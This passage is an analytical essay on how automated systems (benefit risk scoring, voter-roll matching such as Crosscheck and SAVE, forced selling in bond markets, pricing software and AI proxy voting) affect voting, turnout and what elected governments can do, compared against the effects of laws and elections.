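The risk score influenced which families officials suspected, and the all-or-nothing rule determined how much those families lost. If officials had picked the same number of files at random, they would have checked different families, but each one with a gap in its paperwork would have lost just as much. For many victims, the score played no part. A special anti-fraud team investigated childminding agencies and stopped payments to their clients as a group. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised one such operation against 232 families.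 It is unclear how many families would have escaped without the model.

The model gave people higher risk scores if they lacked Dutch nationality, which also meant they could not vote in national elections. Because they could not vote against the politicians responsible, politicians had less reason to listen to their complaints.

### Matching voters across states

Some automated decisions directly determine who can vote. In the United States, each state keeps its own voter register, and people who move to another state often stay on the old state's register. The Interstate Crosscheck Program compared the registers of participating states and listed every pair of registrations with the same first name, last name and date of birth. It recommended cancelling the older registration if the last four digits of the Social Security number also matched and the middle names were consistent. Indiana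 told local officials to cancel the older registration whenever the first name, last name and date of birth matched, without requiring the additional checks.

Such matches are weak evidence of fraud, because in a country this large many people share a name and a birthday. In *One Person, One Vote*, Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) examined 104 million records of votes in the 2012 presidential election and found 763,133 pairs that matched on all three details. They estimated that about 97% of these pairs matched by chance, allowing for names clustering in certain birth years as they go in and out of fashion.

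The rest suggest that about one vote in 4,000 was a double vote, but even that is probably too high. If clerks wrongly recorded 1.3% of non-voters as having voted, those errors alone would explain nearly all the apparent double votes. A check of Philadelphia's records found an error rate of about 1%, which would reduce the estimate to one in 13,000.

Goel and colleagues also had Crosscheck's data on matches between Iowa and other states, including whether the last four digits of the social security numbers agreed. When those digits agreed, the two registrations almost certainly belonged to the same person. There were about 26,000 such pairs in 2012. Both registrations were used to vote in seven of them, and only the older one was used in 2,542. Cancelling the older registrations would have put more than 300 legitimate votes at risk for each double vote it prevented.

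The older registration is often the one in use, partly because states record different dates. Some use the date a person first registered, while others use the date of the last change. Someone who moves away and later returns may also get their original registration date back.

The ratio is based on about a third of one state's matches, those where both Social Security numbers were known. Double voting may be rarer among them than elsewhere, but Goel and colleagues point out that even if it were ten times as common, the rule would still block many more legitimate votes than double votes. The figure also counts all votes put at risk, including those of people who would have noticed the cancellation and registered again.

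### Citizenship checks with SAVE

A much larger matching exercise began in 2025. SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) is a federal system built about 40 years ago to check whether immigrants qualify for public benefits. The Department of Homeland Security linked it to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and let states upload their entire voter registers. An investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune quotes an official as saying his team tested and deployed the new version in two weeks.

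By September 2026, the data system for citizenship checks had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 of them, about one in 2,300, as potential noncitizens, according to government figures in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

SAVE's mistakes mainly involve naturalised citizens. It first checks social security records, which often date from before a person's naturalisation. If these list the person as a noncitizen, it searches other databases. But searching the most accurate naturalisation records requires an immigration number that the system can't always find, and it initially had no access to passport data. The table shows what happened when officials reviewed the flags.

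| Place | Voters flagged | Result of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2,724 | 578 showed that they were citizens |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | 12 were citizens; 14 had stated on their forms that they were not; 58 remained unclear |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 133 remained on a revised list |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 33 remained on a revised list |

The Texas total gives an error rate of 21%, and comes from a state press release quoted in Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026). *1 in 5 'potential noncitizens' flagged by DHS database are citizens* (Stella, 2026) reports that a national study by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, found that 22% of the people flagged were citizens, and that the centre believes the real share is higher. The measured error rate depends on how thoroughly anyone checks the citizenship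 of the people flagged. When ProPublica and The Texas Tribune collected data from 97 Texas counties early in 2026, they could confirm only a little over 5% as citizens. Passport data that SAVE had since acquired cleared 506 of the 578 people in the later count.

These are error rates among flagged voters, and the rate among all voters checked is far lower. If 22% of the 28,635 flags were wrong, SAVE misidentified about 6,300 citizens, or one in 10,000 of the voters it checked. Even if none of them had been able to vote, turnout would have fallen by at most a hundredth of a percentage point. But almost all the errors affect naturalised citizens, who then have to prove again that they belong on the register.

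SAVE also flags people as dead, and does so much more often. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports about 384,000 such flags among some 67 million registrations. There seems to be no published error rate. If only 2% of these flags were wrong, the errors would affect more living voters than the mistakes about citizenship. In Dallas, officials cancelled the registration of a 68-year-old lawyer who had voted regularly for 50 years, and he suspects they thought he had died.

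Local officials helped determine how a flag affected a person's right to vote. Missouri's state government told counties to temporarily bar flagged voters from voting before anyone had confirmed the results. The election board in the city of St. Louis refused, on its lawyer's advice. In Boone County, the clerk found that her staff had helped one of the flagged voters register at his naturalisation ceremony. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Texas sent its list to the counties before checking it against the state's own citizenship records, and that some counties had already removed voters by the time the state did so. Other counties removed nobody. Citizens with the same error in their files could therefore have different voting rights depending on where they lived. Bovens and Zouridis describe discretion moving from officials at the counter to the system, but in these cases local officials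 still decided how much harm the system's errors did.

The results also depend on what SAVE is used for. In Utah, it was useful for confirming that people were citizens, but being flagged was poor evidence that someone was a noncitizen. The state first compared its two million voters with driving licence records, which left the citizenship of 71,314 unclear. SAVE cleared about 62,000 of them, and a manual review cut the remaining 8,836 to 486, according to *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (2026). The final review by Henderson (2026), Utah's Republican lieutenant governor, confirmed 27 noncitizens.

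SAVE also improved on some older methods. In 2019, Texas used its own data to identify 95,000 registered voters as potential noncitizens, more than 30 times as many as SAVE flagged six years later. Many turned out to be naturalised citizens, and the state settled a lawsuit over the list (The Texas Tribune, 2025).

A federal judge blocked the expanded SAVE in June 2026 for breaching privacy law, but the Supreme Court allowed its use again in September while the case continues. Its effect on the midterm elections is unclear, because federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election.

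### How dealings with the state affect participation

Far more people deal with a benefits office than appear on a list of suspect voters. Political scientists use the term policy feedback for how people's experience of a public programme changes their later trust and political participation. A programme can give people money, time or security that makes it easier to take part in politics. It also gives them an idea of how the state treats people like them.

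Joe Soss's *Lessons of Welfare* (1999) compared two American programmes. Parents on the main cash benefit for poor families depended on caseworkers who had wide discretion, and many concluded that speaking up was useless or risky. People on disability insurance, which had more predictable rules, were more likely to believe that the government would listen. The parents were also less likely to vote. But the two groups differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that the programmes caused these differences in attitudes and voting.

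Studies that use random assignment are more convincing. In *Misdemeanor Disenfranchisement?* (2019), Ariel White studied people charged with minor offences in a large Texas county that randomly assigned cases to courtrooms, some harsher than others. Among first-time defendants, a short jail sentence reduced voting at the next election by several percentage points. Turnout fell sharply among Black defendants but did not fall among white ones. However, *Does Incarceration Reduce Voting?* (2017), a study of Pennsylvania prisoners by Gerber and colleagues, found that most or all of the apparent effect of prison disappeared after better adjustment for differences between people who go to prison and people who don't.

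Helpful contact with government can instead raise turnout. In 2008, Oregon used a lottery to offer Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, to some people on its waiting list. Baicker and Finkelstein (2019) estimated in *The Impact of Medicaid Expansion on Voter Participation* that having this insurance raised turnout that November by about 7% of its usual rate. They found no effect at later elections.

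None of these studies separates the effects of automation from those of harsh policy. People made the decisions in Soss's and White's studies, and the Oregon lottery changed who got insurance, not who or what made decisions about it. No study seems to have compared later turnout or trust between people judged by software and people judged by officials under the same rules. Robodebt would be a poor test because it combined automation with an unlawful formula, and because voting is compulsory in Australia, so disillusioned people usually turn out anyway.

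The closest evidence comes from Indiana, which from 2007 handed much of its welfare administration to IBM. The company replaced local caseworkers with online forms, call centres and automated processing, while the rules on who qualified stayed the same. The change reached about two-thirds of the counties before the state cancelled it. Wu and Meyer, in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, compared the counties and found that after a year enrolment had fallen by 15% for food assistance, 24% for cash assistance and 4% for Medicaid. The fall in Medicaid enrolment largely persisted after the system was gone. So automation, at least when combined with the loss of local caseworkers, can exclude people the law meant to help. Wu and Meyer did not study whether the change affected voting.

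A rough calculation suggests that the direct effect on votes was small. If losing Medicaid lowers turnout as much as gaining it raised turnout in Oregon, a 4% fall in enrolment would mean about 0.3% fewer votes from Medicaid recipients. If turnout among the 40,000 recognised victims of the Dutch scandal fell by five percentage points, they would cast about 2,000 fewer votes, and a seat in the Dutch parliament takes about 70,000. Neither figure includes relatives, friends and newspaper readers, who may also have lost trust. The scandal's clearest political effect, the fall of a government, came through news coverage and parliament.

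### The case for automated administration

Human officials are also biased, including those who run elections. White, Nathan and Faller (2015), in *What Do I Need to Vote?*, emailed more than 7,000 local election officials in 48 American states with questions about voting. Emails signed with a Latino name were about five percentage points less likely to get a reply than those signed with a non-Latino white name, and the replies they got were less helpful. A website that shows everyone the same answer cannot discriminate in this way, though an error in that answer would reach everyone who uses the site. Software can also discriminate, as the Dutch risk model did when its designers included nationality as a sign of risk.

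Bovens and Zouridis take the benefits of automation seriously. An expert system has no information about whether a student came by car, and an official's moods and prejudices no longer affect the grant. They cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that decisions in comparable agencies followed the law much better when an expert system supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the system covered only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too heavily for the rest. If that holds generally, an official who merely confirms a score may do worse than either a complete system or an attentive human.

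When the program matches the statute, automation also strengthens democratic control, because it applies the elected legislature's rule to every case and no official can quietly ignore that rule. Robodebt's program did not match the statute, so it broke the law just as consistently. Even a program that matches the statute perfectly has a problem that Bovens and Zouridis call digital rigidity. Legislators cannot foresee every situation, and a driver who missed a speed limit because the sign was gone no longer has anyone to tell. People who can no longer explain themselves lose a small part of their voice, even if decisions improve on average.

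The strongest evidence for automation concerns take-up, the share of eligible people who receive a benefit. Massachusetts used to enrol people automatically in free health insurance if they qualified but had not chosen a plan. Shepard and Wagner, in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?*, found that enrolment fell by about a third when the state stopped doing this and required people to fill in one more form to choose a plan themselves.

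Oregon applied the same idea to voting. In 2016, it began automatically registering eligible citizens from its driving licence agency's records unless they opted out. This added about 272,000 people to the register that year, and about 98,000 of them voted in November, according to *Who Votes With Automatic Voter Registration?* (2017), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Their votes made up nearly 5% of all those cast in the state. Some of these people would have registered anyway, so the true effect was smaller, but the number added was probably still well above the number of citizens SAVE appears to have flagged wrongly, which was about 6,300 across 26 states.

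Oregon and Missouri both compared voter registers with other government records. Oregon's legislature had decided to use matches to add people to the register, while Missouri officials decided that people who were flagged could not vote until someone had checked the flag.

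## Can automated markets limit what elected governments do?

Elected governments avoid some policies because they expect investors and employers to react badly, and automation can make that reaction faster and larger. The political scientist Charles Lindblom described this constraint in *The Market as Prison* (1982), before software did much of the trading. Suppose a government doubles the minimum wage. Some employers hire fewer people, and others cancel a new factory or build it abroad. Each is only looking after its own costs, and nobody has to organise them. Unemployment then rises, and the government may lose the next election. Farrelly (2007) summarises the argument in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, writing that many market reforms trigger such punishments automatically, so no party that wants to govern proposes them.

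The punishment rarely has to happen, because governments learn to anticipate it. In an earlier book, *Politics and Markets* (1977), Lindblom argued that officials defer to business because they know that jobs and growth depend on it. Such an official "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured", in a passage that Blokland quotes in *Politics is no Match for Business*. This is structural power. U.S. Steel's reputation had the same effect on local politicians in Gary.

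Anticipation also makes the theory hard to test, since researchers see neither the abandoned policy nor the punishment. Paster (2015), in *Bringing Power Back In*, reviews attempts to test it and finds mixed results. In one study of American corporate taxes, cuts correlated with business spending on elections but not with falls in investment. Another study, covering 16 rich democracies, found that low investment led to tax cuts. The effect was small, though larger in economic crises.

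Business also loses many political battles. Culpepper's *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* (2017) therefore treats structural power as mutual dependence, in which some states can also play companies off against each other. According to Kalaitzake's *Structural Power without Structure* (2022), other critics object to the idea that markets discipline politicians automatically, arguing that the pressure depends heavily on a country's institutions and economic strength. Lindblom's "prison" is probably too strong a word for a constraint that varies so much.

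### What automation adds

The most obvious change is speed. Bond prices can move within minutes of a minister's speech, before parliament has debated the policy, while a company may need years to move a factory, which gives voters time to see how a policy works. Shared risk models matter too, because funds that use them tend to sell at the same time.

Rules that trigger selling may matter most. Suppose a fund limits how much the value of its government bonds may swing, and is at that limit with £100 million of bonds and volatility of 8%. If volatility rises to 12%, the fund must cut its holding to about £67 million. It would sell the same amount whether the government had announced a reckless budget or a sensible one that traders had misunderstood.

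Lindblom's investors react to the policy itself, while a rule of this kind reacts to price movements, which other funds' sales may have caused. The total punishment can then be much larger than investors' opinion of the policy would justify. The rule can have this effect without software, since a fund manager who follows a contract to the letter will also sell. The British bond market provided a test in 2022.

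### The gilt crisis of September 2022

On Friday 23 September 2022, Britain's finance minister, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts of about £45 billion a year without explaining how he would pay for them or publishing an independent forecast. Investors sold British government bonds, known as gilts. When a bond's price falls, its yield rises, and the government has to offer a similar yield on new borrowing. Within four days, the yield on 30-year gilts had risen by more than one percentage point.

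Pension funds turned this into a crisis through liability-driven investment (LDI). A pension scheme that owes money decades from now looks worse off when interest rates fall, because it needs more money today to meet the same promise. Long-term gilts gain value when rates fall, so they offset this risk. Many schemes could not afford enough gilts and put money into LDI funds, which borrowed to buy more. Losses spread as follows:

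1. Gilt prices fell, so the LDI funds' lenders demanded more collateral.
2. The funds asked the pension schemes for money.
3. If it did not arrive in time, the funds sold gilts and repaid some of their debt.
4. The sales pushed gilt prices down further, which led to more demands for collateral.

*What caused the LDI crisis?* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) gives the example of a scheme with £100 that puts £30 into an LDI fund. The fund borrows £120 and buys £150 of gilts, so its assets are five times its capital. If gilt prices fall by 10%, the gilts are worth £135 and the fund's capital falls to £15. To get back to a ratio of five, it must sell £60 of gilts, or 44% of its holdings. If prices fall by 20%, the fund's capital is gone, although the scheme still has £70 elsewhere.

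Most funds had borrowed less than this. The average ratio was 1.9 at the start of September, when a 10% fall in prices would have required a fund with that ratio to sell only 10% of its remaining gilts. But the ratio had reached almost 2.4 by Kwarteng's announcement, because gilt prices had fallen and the funds had borrowed another £17 billion. *Fire Sales of Safe Assets*, a longer paper by the same economists, reports that it later peaked at about 2.8.

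That paper estimates that LDI funds sold about £25 billion of gilts in five weeks, 30% of it in the first five days. An earlier study, Pinter's *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis* (2023), put sales at £36 billion in three weeks, 70% of it by three firms, according to Central Banking's *BoE paper explores 'anatomy' of gilts crisis*. The later estimate leaves out schemes that held LDI investments in their own separate accounts, which may explain some of the difference.

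By the evening of Tuesday 27 September, several LDI funds had told the Bank of England that their debts would soon exceed their assets. The funds would have had to start winding up the next morning, and their lenders would probably have sold the gilts they held as collateral. Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor, warned of a "potentially self-reinforcing spiral" in a letter quoted in Wolf Street's *Bank of England Explains Why Intervention Wasn't Pivot to QE* (2022). On Wednesday the Bank began buying long-term gilts. It promised to stop on 14 October and bought £19.3 billion in all.

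The government retreated in stages. On 3 October it dropped its plan to abolish the top rate of income tax. On 14 October, the last day of the Bank's purchases, Prime Minister Liz Truss dismissed Kwarteng and abandoned her plan to stop a rise in corporation tax. Kwarteng's successor reversed most of the remaining tax cuts three days later, and Truss announced her resignation on 20 October. The House of Commons had been in recess from the day of Kwarteng's announcement until 11 October, so the market had reacted well before Parliament could vote on most of the plan.

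### How much of the fall was forced, and how much was automated?

Pinter and colleagues estimate that forced selling by LDI funds caused about half of the fall in gilt prices. They compared gilts with similar repayment dates that were traded in the same hour. News about the budget should have affected such gilts almost equally, so if those that LDI funds owned in large amounts fell further, the extra fall was probably due to the funds' selling.

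Before the announcement, the two groups of gilts moved together. Afterwards, the gilts that LDI funds held most heavily became cheaper than the others, by 3.3% on average in the first two weeks and 6.3% in the third. The gap peaked at about 7% and had disappeared by the end of October. A lasting gap would have suggested that the funds had sold because they knew something bad about those particular gilts.

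One half is probably a low estimate, because the comparison misses any fall that forced sales caused in the prices of gilts LDI funds did not own. The Bank's purchases also stopped the selling from going further. The other half may not all be due to the tax cuts. The day before the budget, the Bank had announced that it would start selling gilts from its own holdings, and some commentators also blame that.

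Nobody seems to have estimated how much of the selling was automated. The demands for collateral were the closest to automatic, because contracts set them by a formula based on market prices. Funds' own rules also required action when their capital fell too low, often to between 5% and 10% of assets, but managers had some choice between raising money from the pension schemes and selling gilts. Managers who could not get the money in time had little choice but to sell, so some of these decisions were in effect automated, even if a person placed the order.

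Human decisions were the slowest part of the process. Pension schemes as a whole had plenty of assets, and the LDI funds' debt was at most 15% to 20% of the schemes' and funds' combined balance sheet. Higher yields had also improved the schemes' finances by reducing the present value of the pensions they owed. But trustees often had to approve a transfer formally, and some funds had more than 20 small schemes as investors, each with a reason to wait for the others to pay first. The share of gilts that these pooled funds sold was 13 percentage points higher than the share sold by funds with a single investor. Life insurers held similar assets but had much less trouble, because they kept their debt on their own balance sheets.

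Hedge funds could have profited by buying the cheap gilts early, but trading data suggest that they waited for the lowest price. The crisis therefore came from fast rules, slow committees and deliberate human strategy. More automation might have helped in one respect, because a standing instruction to transfer money from schemes to LDI funds would have prevented some of the sales.

The political effect of forced selling is less certain than its effect on prices. Without it, yields would still have risen sharply, and the government might have reversed some of its policy anyway, because the pound had fallen to a record low against the dollar and many Conservative MPs opposed cutting the top rate of tax. But the gap between the two groups of gilts was widest in the week that ended with Kwarteng's dismissal, so forced selling, which had the least to do with investors' views of his policy, was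 affecting prices most when that policy collapsed.

### The American sell-off of April 2025

On 2 April 2025, President Donald Trump announced much higher tariffs than investors had expected. Yields on Treasuries, the American government's bonds, fell at first, as they usually do when investors look for safety. After a few days they began to rise. The 30-year yield rose by 0.46 percentage points in the week to 11 April, the largest weekly rise in nearly four decades, according to State Street Global Advisors' *Making sense of the current US Treasury market*. On 9 April, Trump paused many of the tariffs for 90 days.

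This time there is direct evidence that the bond market influenced the decision. Trump told reporters that he had been watching it and that people had become "a little queasy". EMEA Tribune's *How the ‘trade of the year’ in the bond market* reports that analysts also attributed the pause partly to fear of a wider crisis. Trump retreated only in part, keeping a 10% tariff on most countries and raising the tariffs on China.

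The cause of the sell-off is disputed. Early reports blamed the basis trade, in which hedge funds buy Treasuries and sell futures, which are contracts to deliver Treasuries later at a fixed price. The funds borrow heavily because they profit from only a small difference between the two prices. Fortune (2025) put the trade at $800 billion and warned that the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, might have to step in if the trade collapsed. In Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds drive US Treasury selloff amid broad deleveraging*, one hedge fund manager said funds were liquidating these trades "furiously".

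Roberto Perli, who manages the Federal Reserve's market operations, found no evidence of this. He used market data, which are better evidence than one manager's impression. In his speech *Recent Developments in Treasury Market Liquidity and Funding Conditions* (2025), he said that hedge funds could still borrow at fairly stable rates and that the gap between Treasury and futures prices had barely moved. The gap had jumped by about one percentage point in March 2020, when hedge funds probably did abandon the trade in large numbers.

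Perli instead blamed part of the rise in yields on a different bet. Many funds had borrowed to buy long-term Treasuries and used interest-rate swaps to hedge against general changes in rates. They were betting that Treasuries would do better than swaps, because looser banking rules might lead banks to buy more Treasuries. After the tariff announcement, Treasuries did worse than swaps. A fund that has borrowed heavily can lose much of its capital on a small move, so its risk limits require it to sell quickly. Some lenders also demanded more collateral, according to Cyprus Mail's *Tariff fears trigger hedge fund unwind and yield spike* (2025).

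Other investors may have sold for reasons closer to those Lindblom described. A Nomura strategist quoted by Barbuscia and Chavez-Dreyfuss saw signs of heavy selling by foreign investors who had not borrowed to buy and may simply have wanted to own less American debt. State Street Global Advisors also mentions funds that trade by formula, including those that follow price trends. These funds are the clearest candidates for automated selling, but nobody has shown how much they sold. The Federal Reserve had little data on how much hedge funds sold, according to MNI's *Treasury Market Trading Stayed Orderly In April*, so there is no reliable American equivalent of the British estimate of one half.

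The Treasury market also held up better than Britain's bond market had. Trading became more expensive, but *How Has Treasury Market Liquidity Fared in 2025?* (Fleming, 2025) found that liquidity worsened only briefly, and by about as much as past episodes of similar volatility would suggest. The Federal Reserve did not have to make emergency purchases. A market can therefore influence a government without breaking down. Forced selling may have contributed to that influence without being its main source.

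### Prices that rise without an agreement

Automated markets can also work against public policy by raising prices. Governments rely on competition to keep fuel and rent affordable, and pricing software can weaken competition even if firms never discuss prices.

If two petrol stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a profit of 10 cents a litre, each earns €100 a day. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and takes all the customers, it earns €160 a day. If the rival needs a week to respond, the price cut brings in an extra €420. If the rival's software matches the cut within ten minutes, the gain is about 40 cents, and from then on both stations earn €80 a day. With software this fast, neither station has much reason to cut prices, and each can see this without talking to the other.

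Pricing software can also learn to collude on its own. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs compete by setting prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, even though they had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate. They also learned to respond to a price cut with a temporary price war before returning to high prices.

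The best-known evidence from a real market is about German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied the years around 2017, when pricing software became widely available there. They could not see which stations used the software, so they inferred it when a station suddenly began to change prices more often and respond to rivals faster. Profit margins rose by about 9% at adopting stations with competitors nearby, but did not rise at those without. In areas with only two stations, margins did not change if one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did.

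This pattern suggests that the software reduced competition. If it had only helped stations to predict demand, those without competitors should have benefited too. The increase appeared about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would fit programs that needed time to learn. But the study relied on pricing behaviour to infer which stations had adopted the software, and it had no direct evidence of how the programs worked. German law also contributed. It requires stations to report price changes immediately so that drivers can compare them, and the same data probably help software to track rivals' prices.

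Competition law has difficulty with such cases. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that restrain trade, but firms may legally watch each other and independently charge the same high price. Prosecutors usually look for messages or meetings that show a common understanding. If two firms' pricing programs have each learned to avoid price cuts, there may be no such evidence, and the firms' managers may not know what the programs have learned.

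The RealPage case was easier because people had knowingly shared information. RealPage sells software that recommends rents, and many competing landlords gave it confidential lease data. The Justice Department and eight states sued the company in August 2024, alleging that landlords had in effect agreed to let a common adviser align their rents. RealPage denied wrongdoing and said landlords were free to reject its recommendations. In November 2025 it agreed to a proposed settlement that would stop its software from using competitors' recent confidential data to set rents. The settlement included no admission of liability, so it left open how far the law on agreements reaches.

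In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), an appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software, holding that their separate decisions to license it did not unlawfully restrain trade. Since late 2025, New York law has treated landlords as colluding if they knowingly or recklessly let software coordinate their rents, even without proof of a traditional agreement.

These price effects constrain governments less dramatically than a bond crisis does. If a government raises housing benefit and landlords' software responds to the extra demand with higher rents, some of the money goes to landlords. The same can happen when landlords set rents themselves, and no study seems to have measured how much pricing software adds to this effect.

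### Shareholder votes by default

Investors can also influence companies by voting their shares, including on political matters such as carbon emissions and lobbying. Voting is especially important for index fund managers, who have to hold shares in every company in an index and so cannot easily sell those they dislike. *From exit to control* (Braun 2022) argues that large asset managers' power increasingly comes from this control over companies and less from the threat to withdraw money.

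Because a large asset manager votes at thousands of shareholder meetings a year, many managers have relied on proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote. *The Realities of Robo-Voting* (Doyle, 2018), published by a business group critical of these advisers, counted 175 investors, together managing more than $5 trillion, that had voted in line with the largest adviser, ISS, over 95% of the time. This does not prove that they copied ISS, because most votes are routine and nearly everyone agrees on them.

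Malenko and Shen (2016) provide better evidence in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*. ISS, a proxy adviser, used to examine executives' pay more closely if a company's share returns fell below a fixed cutoff. Companies just below the cutoff were otherwise like those just above it, but were more likely to get a negative recommendation. Malenko and Shen estimated that such a recommendation reduced shareholders' support by about 25 percentage points. A numerical rule at one firm could therefore change votes at companies across the market.

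Some of this work is now moving to AI. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management business said it would stop using outside proxy advisers for American votes. Instead, an internal AI tool called Proxy IQ would analyse data from more than 3,000 company meetings and give recommendations to the firm's portfolio managers. If other large asset managers build their own systems, their votes may become less uniform than when many of them bought advice from ISS, though they may stay just as uniform if the systems rely on similar language models.

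Small investors can also hand over their votes in advance. In September 2025, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission raised no objection to a plan by the oil company ExxonMobil to let small investors sign up to vote automatically with its board. These investors own nearly 40% of the company and most do not normally vote, so if even a moderate share of them signed up, management could gain a large block of votes against climate proposals. They can cancel the instruction or vote differently at any meeting, but few people change a default.

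Shareholder votes do not directly limit what a legislature can do, because a law on emissions or lobbying overrides them. They matter most where governments have left a question to companies.

### How much control governments keep

Markets constrained governments long before computers did much of the trading. François Mitterrand became president of France in 1981 with a programme of nationalisation and higher spending. Money left the country, the government devalued the franc three times, and in 1983 it turned to austerity. In September 1992, currency traders forced Britain out of Europe's exchange rate system in a single day. Markets could therefore already act quickly against a government, and some of what looks like the power of algorithms is the older power of markets that Lindblom described.

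Central banks can also override a market if they are willing to create enough money. The National Institute of Economic and Social Research, NIESR (2024), judges that the Bank of England acted "with great success" in 2022 as a buyer when others would not buy. The Bank had sold all the gilts it bought by January 2023. In *Financial stability buy/sell tools* (2023), Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues describe the aim as protecting financial stability. The strict end date made clear that the Bank was not trying to protect the budget. Pinter and colleagues think the date also helped end the crisis, because it gave pension schemes a reason to move money quickly and other buyers a reason to return.

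An elected government cannot always count on such help, because most central banks are independent and can constrain a government by withholding support. Greece's central bank could not create euros on its own authority. In the summer of 2015, the European Central Bank refused to increase its emergency support for Greek banks, which had to close for three weeks. Greek voters rejected the creditors' terms in a referendum on 5 July, but about a week later their government accepted terms that were at least as harsh.

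States also write the rules that markets operate under. As The New York Review of Books summarises Lindblom's own view, markets exist only under the protection of political authority. British law let pension schemes borrow only for short periods and only to obtain cash. This was one reason they borrowed through separate LDI funds, and that separation made the 2022 crisis much worse. Officials could have seen this weakness earlier and changed the rules without giving up any tax or spending policy.

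In March 2023, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee recommended that LDI funds be able to survive a rise in gilt yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. Pinter and colleagues think limits on borrowing are useful in the short term, but that faster transfers between pension schemes and LDI funds would do more to prevent another crisis. With either measure, investors could still sell gilts because they disliked a budget, but they would be less likely to have to sell because others were selling.

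## Is the total effect larger than that of laws and elections?

Nobody can calculate a single total to compare with the effect of laws and elections, because the different effects have no common unit. To add up the shift in opinions on X, the citizens whom SAVE wrongly flagged and the forced selling of gilts, someone would have to make a political judgement about, for instance, how many changed opinions equal one lost vote.

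The total effect of laws can't be measured directly either, because nobody can observe a modern country without them. Automated decisions and laws also overlap. A law on housing benefit takes effect through software, and a platform depends on laws about contracts and property.

Researchers can still make narrower comparisons. They can look at how much automated decisions change an outcome compared with laws and elections, how much choice the law leaves to software designers, and which prevails when a government and an automated system conflict.

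### Effects on turnout

Turnout is the easiest outcome to compare, because public records show who voted and researchers have studied the effects of both platforms and election laws. The message that Facebook showed in 2010 added about 340,000 votes, or 0.14% of the American voting-age population. The table's estimates for laws come from *The participatory and partisan impacts of mandatory vote-by-mail* (Barber and Holbein, 2020), *Strict Id Laws Don't Stop Voters* (Cantoni and Pons, 2021) and *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout* (Fowler, 2013).

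| Measure | Place and period | Change in turnout (percentage points) | Effect on parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's election-day message | United States, 2010 | +0.14 | Not measured |
| Strict voter-ID laws | American states, 2008–2018 | No clear change (−3.0 to +2.8) | No fall in turnout among either party's supporters |
| Postal ballots for every voter | American counties, 1992–2018 | +1.8 to +2.9 | Democrats +0.7 points (−0.7 to +2.0) |
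| Compulsory voting | Australian states, first half of the 20th century | +24 | Labor +7 to +10 points |

Barber and Holbein compared counties that began to send every voter a postal ballot with counties that did not. In a simple comparison, turnout seemed to change before the counties switched, which the law cannot have caused. They therefore accounted for each county's long-term trend and looked for sudden departures from it. The estimated increase in turnout is 1.8 percentage points as a share of all residents, including children, or 2.9 points as a share of citizens old enough to vote. Across the whole country, either figure would mean roughly six million more votes, about 18 times as many as Facebook's message added.

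The result for voter-ID laws is much less precise, even though the study used 1.6 billion observations, because the laws vary by state and only some states changed their rules. The confidence interval, as reported in a summary by the textbook site PoliSciData, could include a fall in turnout 20 times the size of Facebook's effect. Political parties may also have offset some of the harm, since Cantoni and Pons found that the laws made non-white voters 4.7 percentage points more likely to hear from a campaign.

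Compulsory voting can have a large political effect. Australia's authorities enforce it leniently but can punish people who don't vote, according to the Parliament of Australia's *A century of compulsory voting and the character of Australian democracy*. The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government concludes in a research summary that such laws raise turnout most where the state enforces penalties, and probably move policy to the left. Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid found that compulsory voting in Switzerland raised support for left-wing positions in referendums by up to 20 percentage points.

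Differences between the settings affect the comparison. Facebook showed a reminder for one day, at a congressional election in which 37.8% of the voting-age population voted. Postal voting makes voting easier for as long as the law lasts, and Australia adopted compulsory voting long before television. Facebook's message was a deliberate campaign by the company, so it indicates what a platform could do rather than what its ordinary ranking does.

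Comparing one message with another is fairer. In *Results from a 2020 field experiment encouraging voting by mail*, people who received a postcard were 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote by post, and their overall turnout was 0.2 points higher, which could be chance. Facebook's 2010 message directly raised turnout by 0.39 points, not counting any effect on friends. Online and printed reminders may therefore have effects of similar size, but Facebook could reach 60 million people in a day.

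The statistician Andrew Gelman doubted that effects this small matter. In National Geographic's *A 61 million person experiment on Facebook*, he said that a tenth of a percentage point "sounds like zero to me" and compared the effects with those of recent news and political adverts. James Fowler, one of the Facebook researchers (not the Anthony Fowler who wrote the study of Australia), replied that the effects came from a single message. According to Bond and colleagues' figures, turnout grew by 0.6 points between the 2006 and 2010 congressional elections, so the message could account for almost a quarter of that growth.

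### What repetition would change

If Facebook had shown the message at ten federal elections over 20 years, with the same effect each time, it would have added 3.4 million votes. But a postal voting law would also have applied at all ten elections and added about 60 million, so repetition alone doesn't change the ratio between the two effects.

Habit could increase the message's effect. Suppose half of the people it brought to the polls voted out of habit at the next election, half of those did so again at the following one, and so on. With a new message at each election, the increase in turnout would approach 0.28 points. If nine in ten kept voting each time, it would approach 1.4 points, still less than either estimate for postal voting. Habit would also strengthen the effect of the law.

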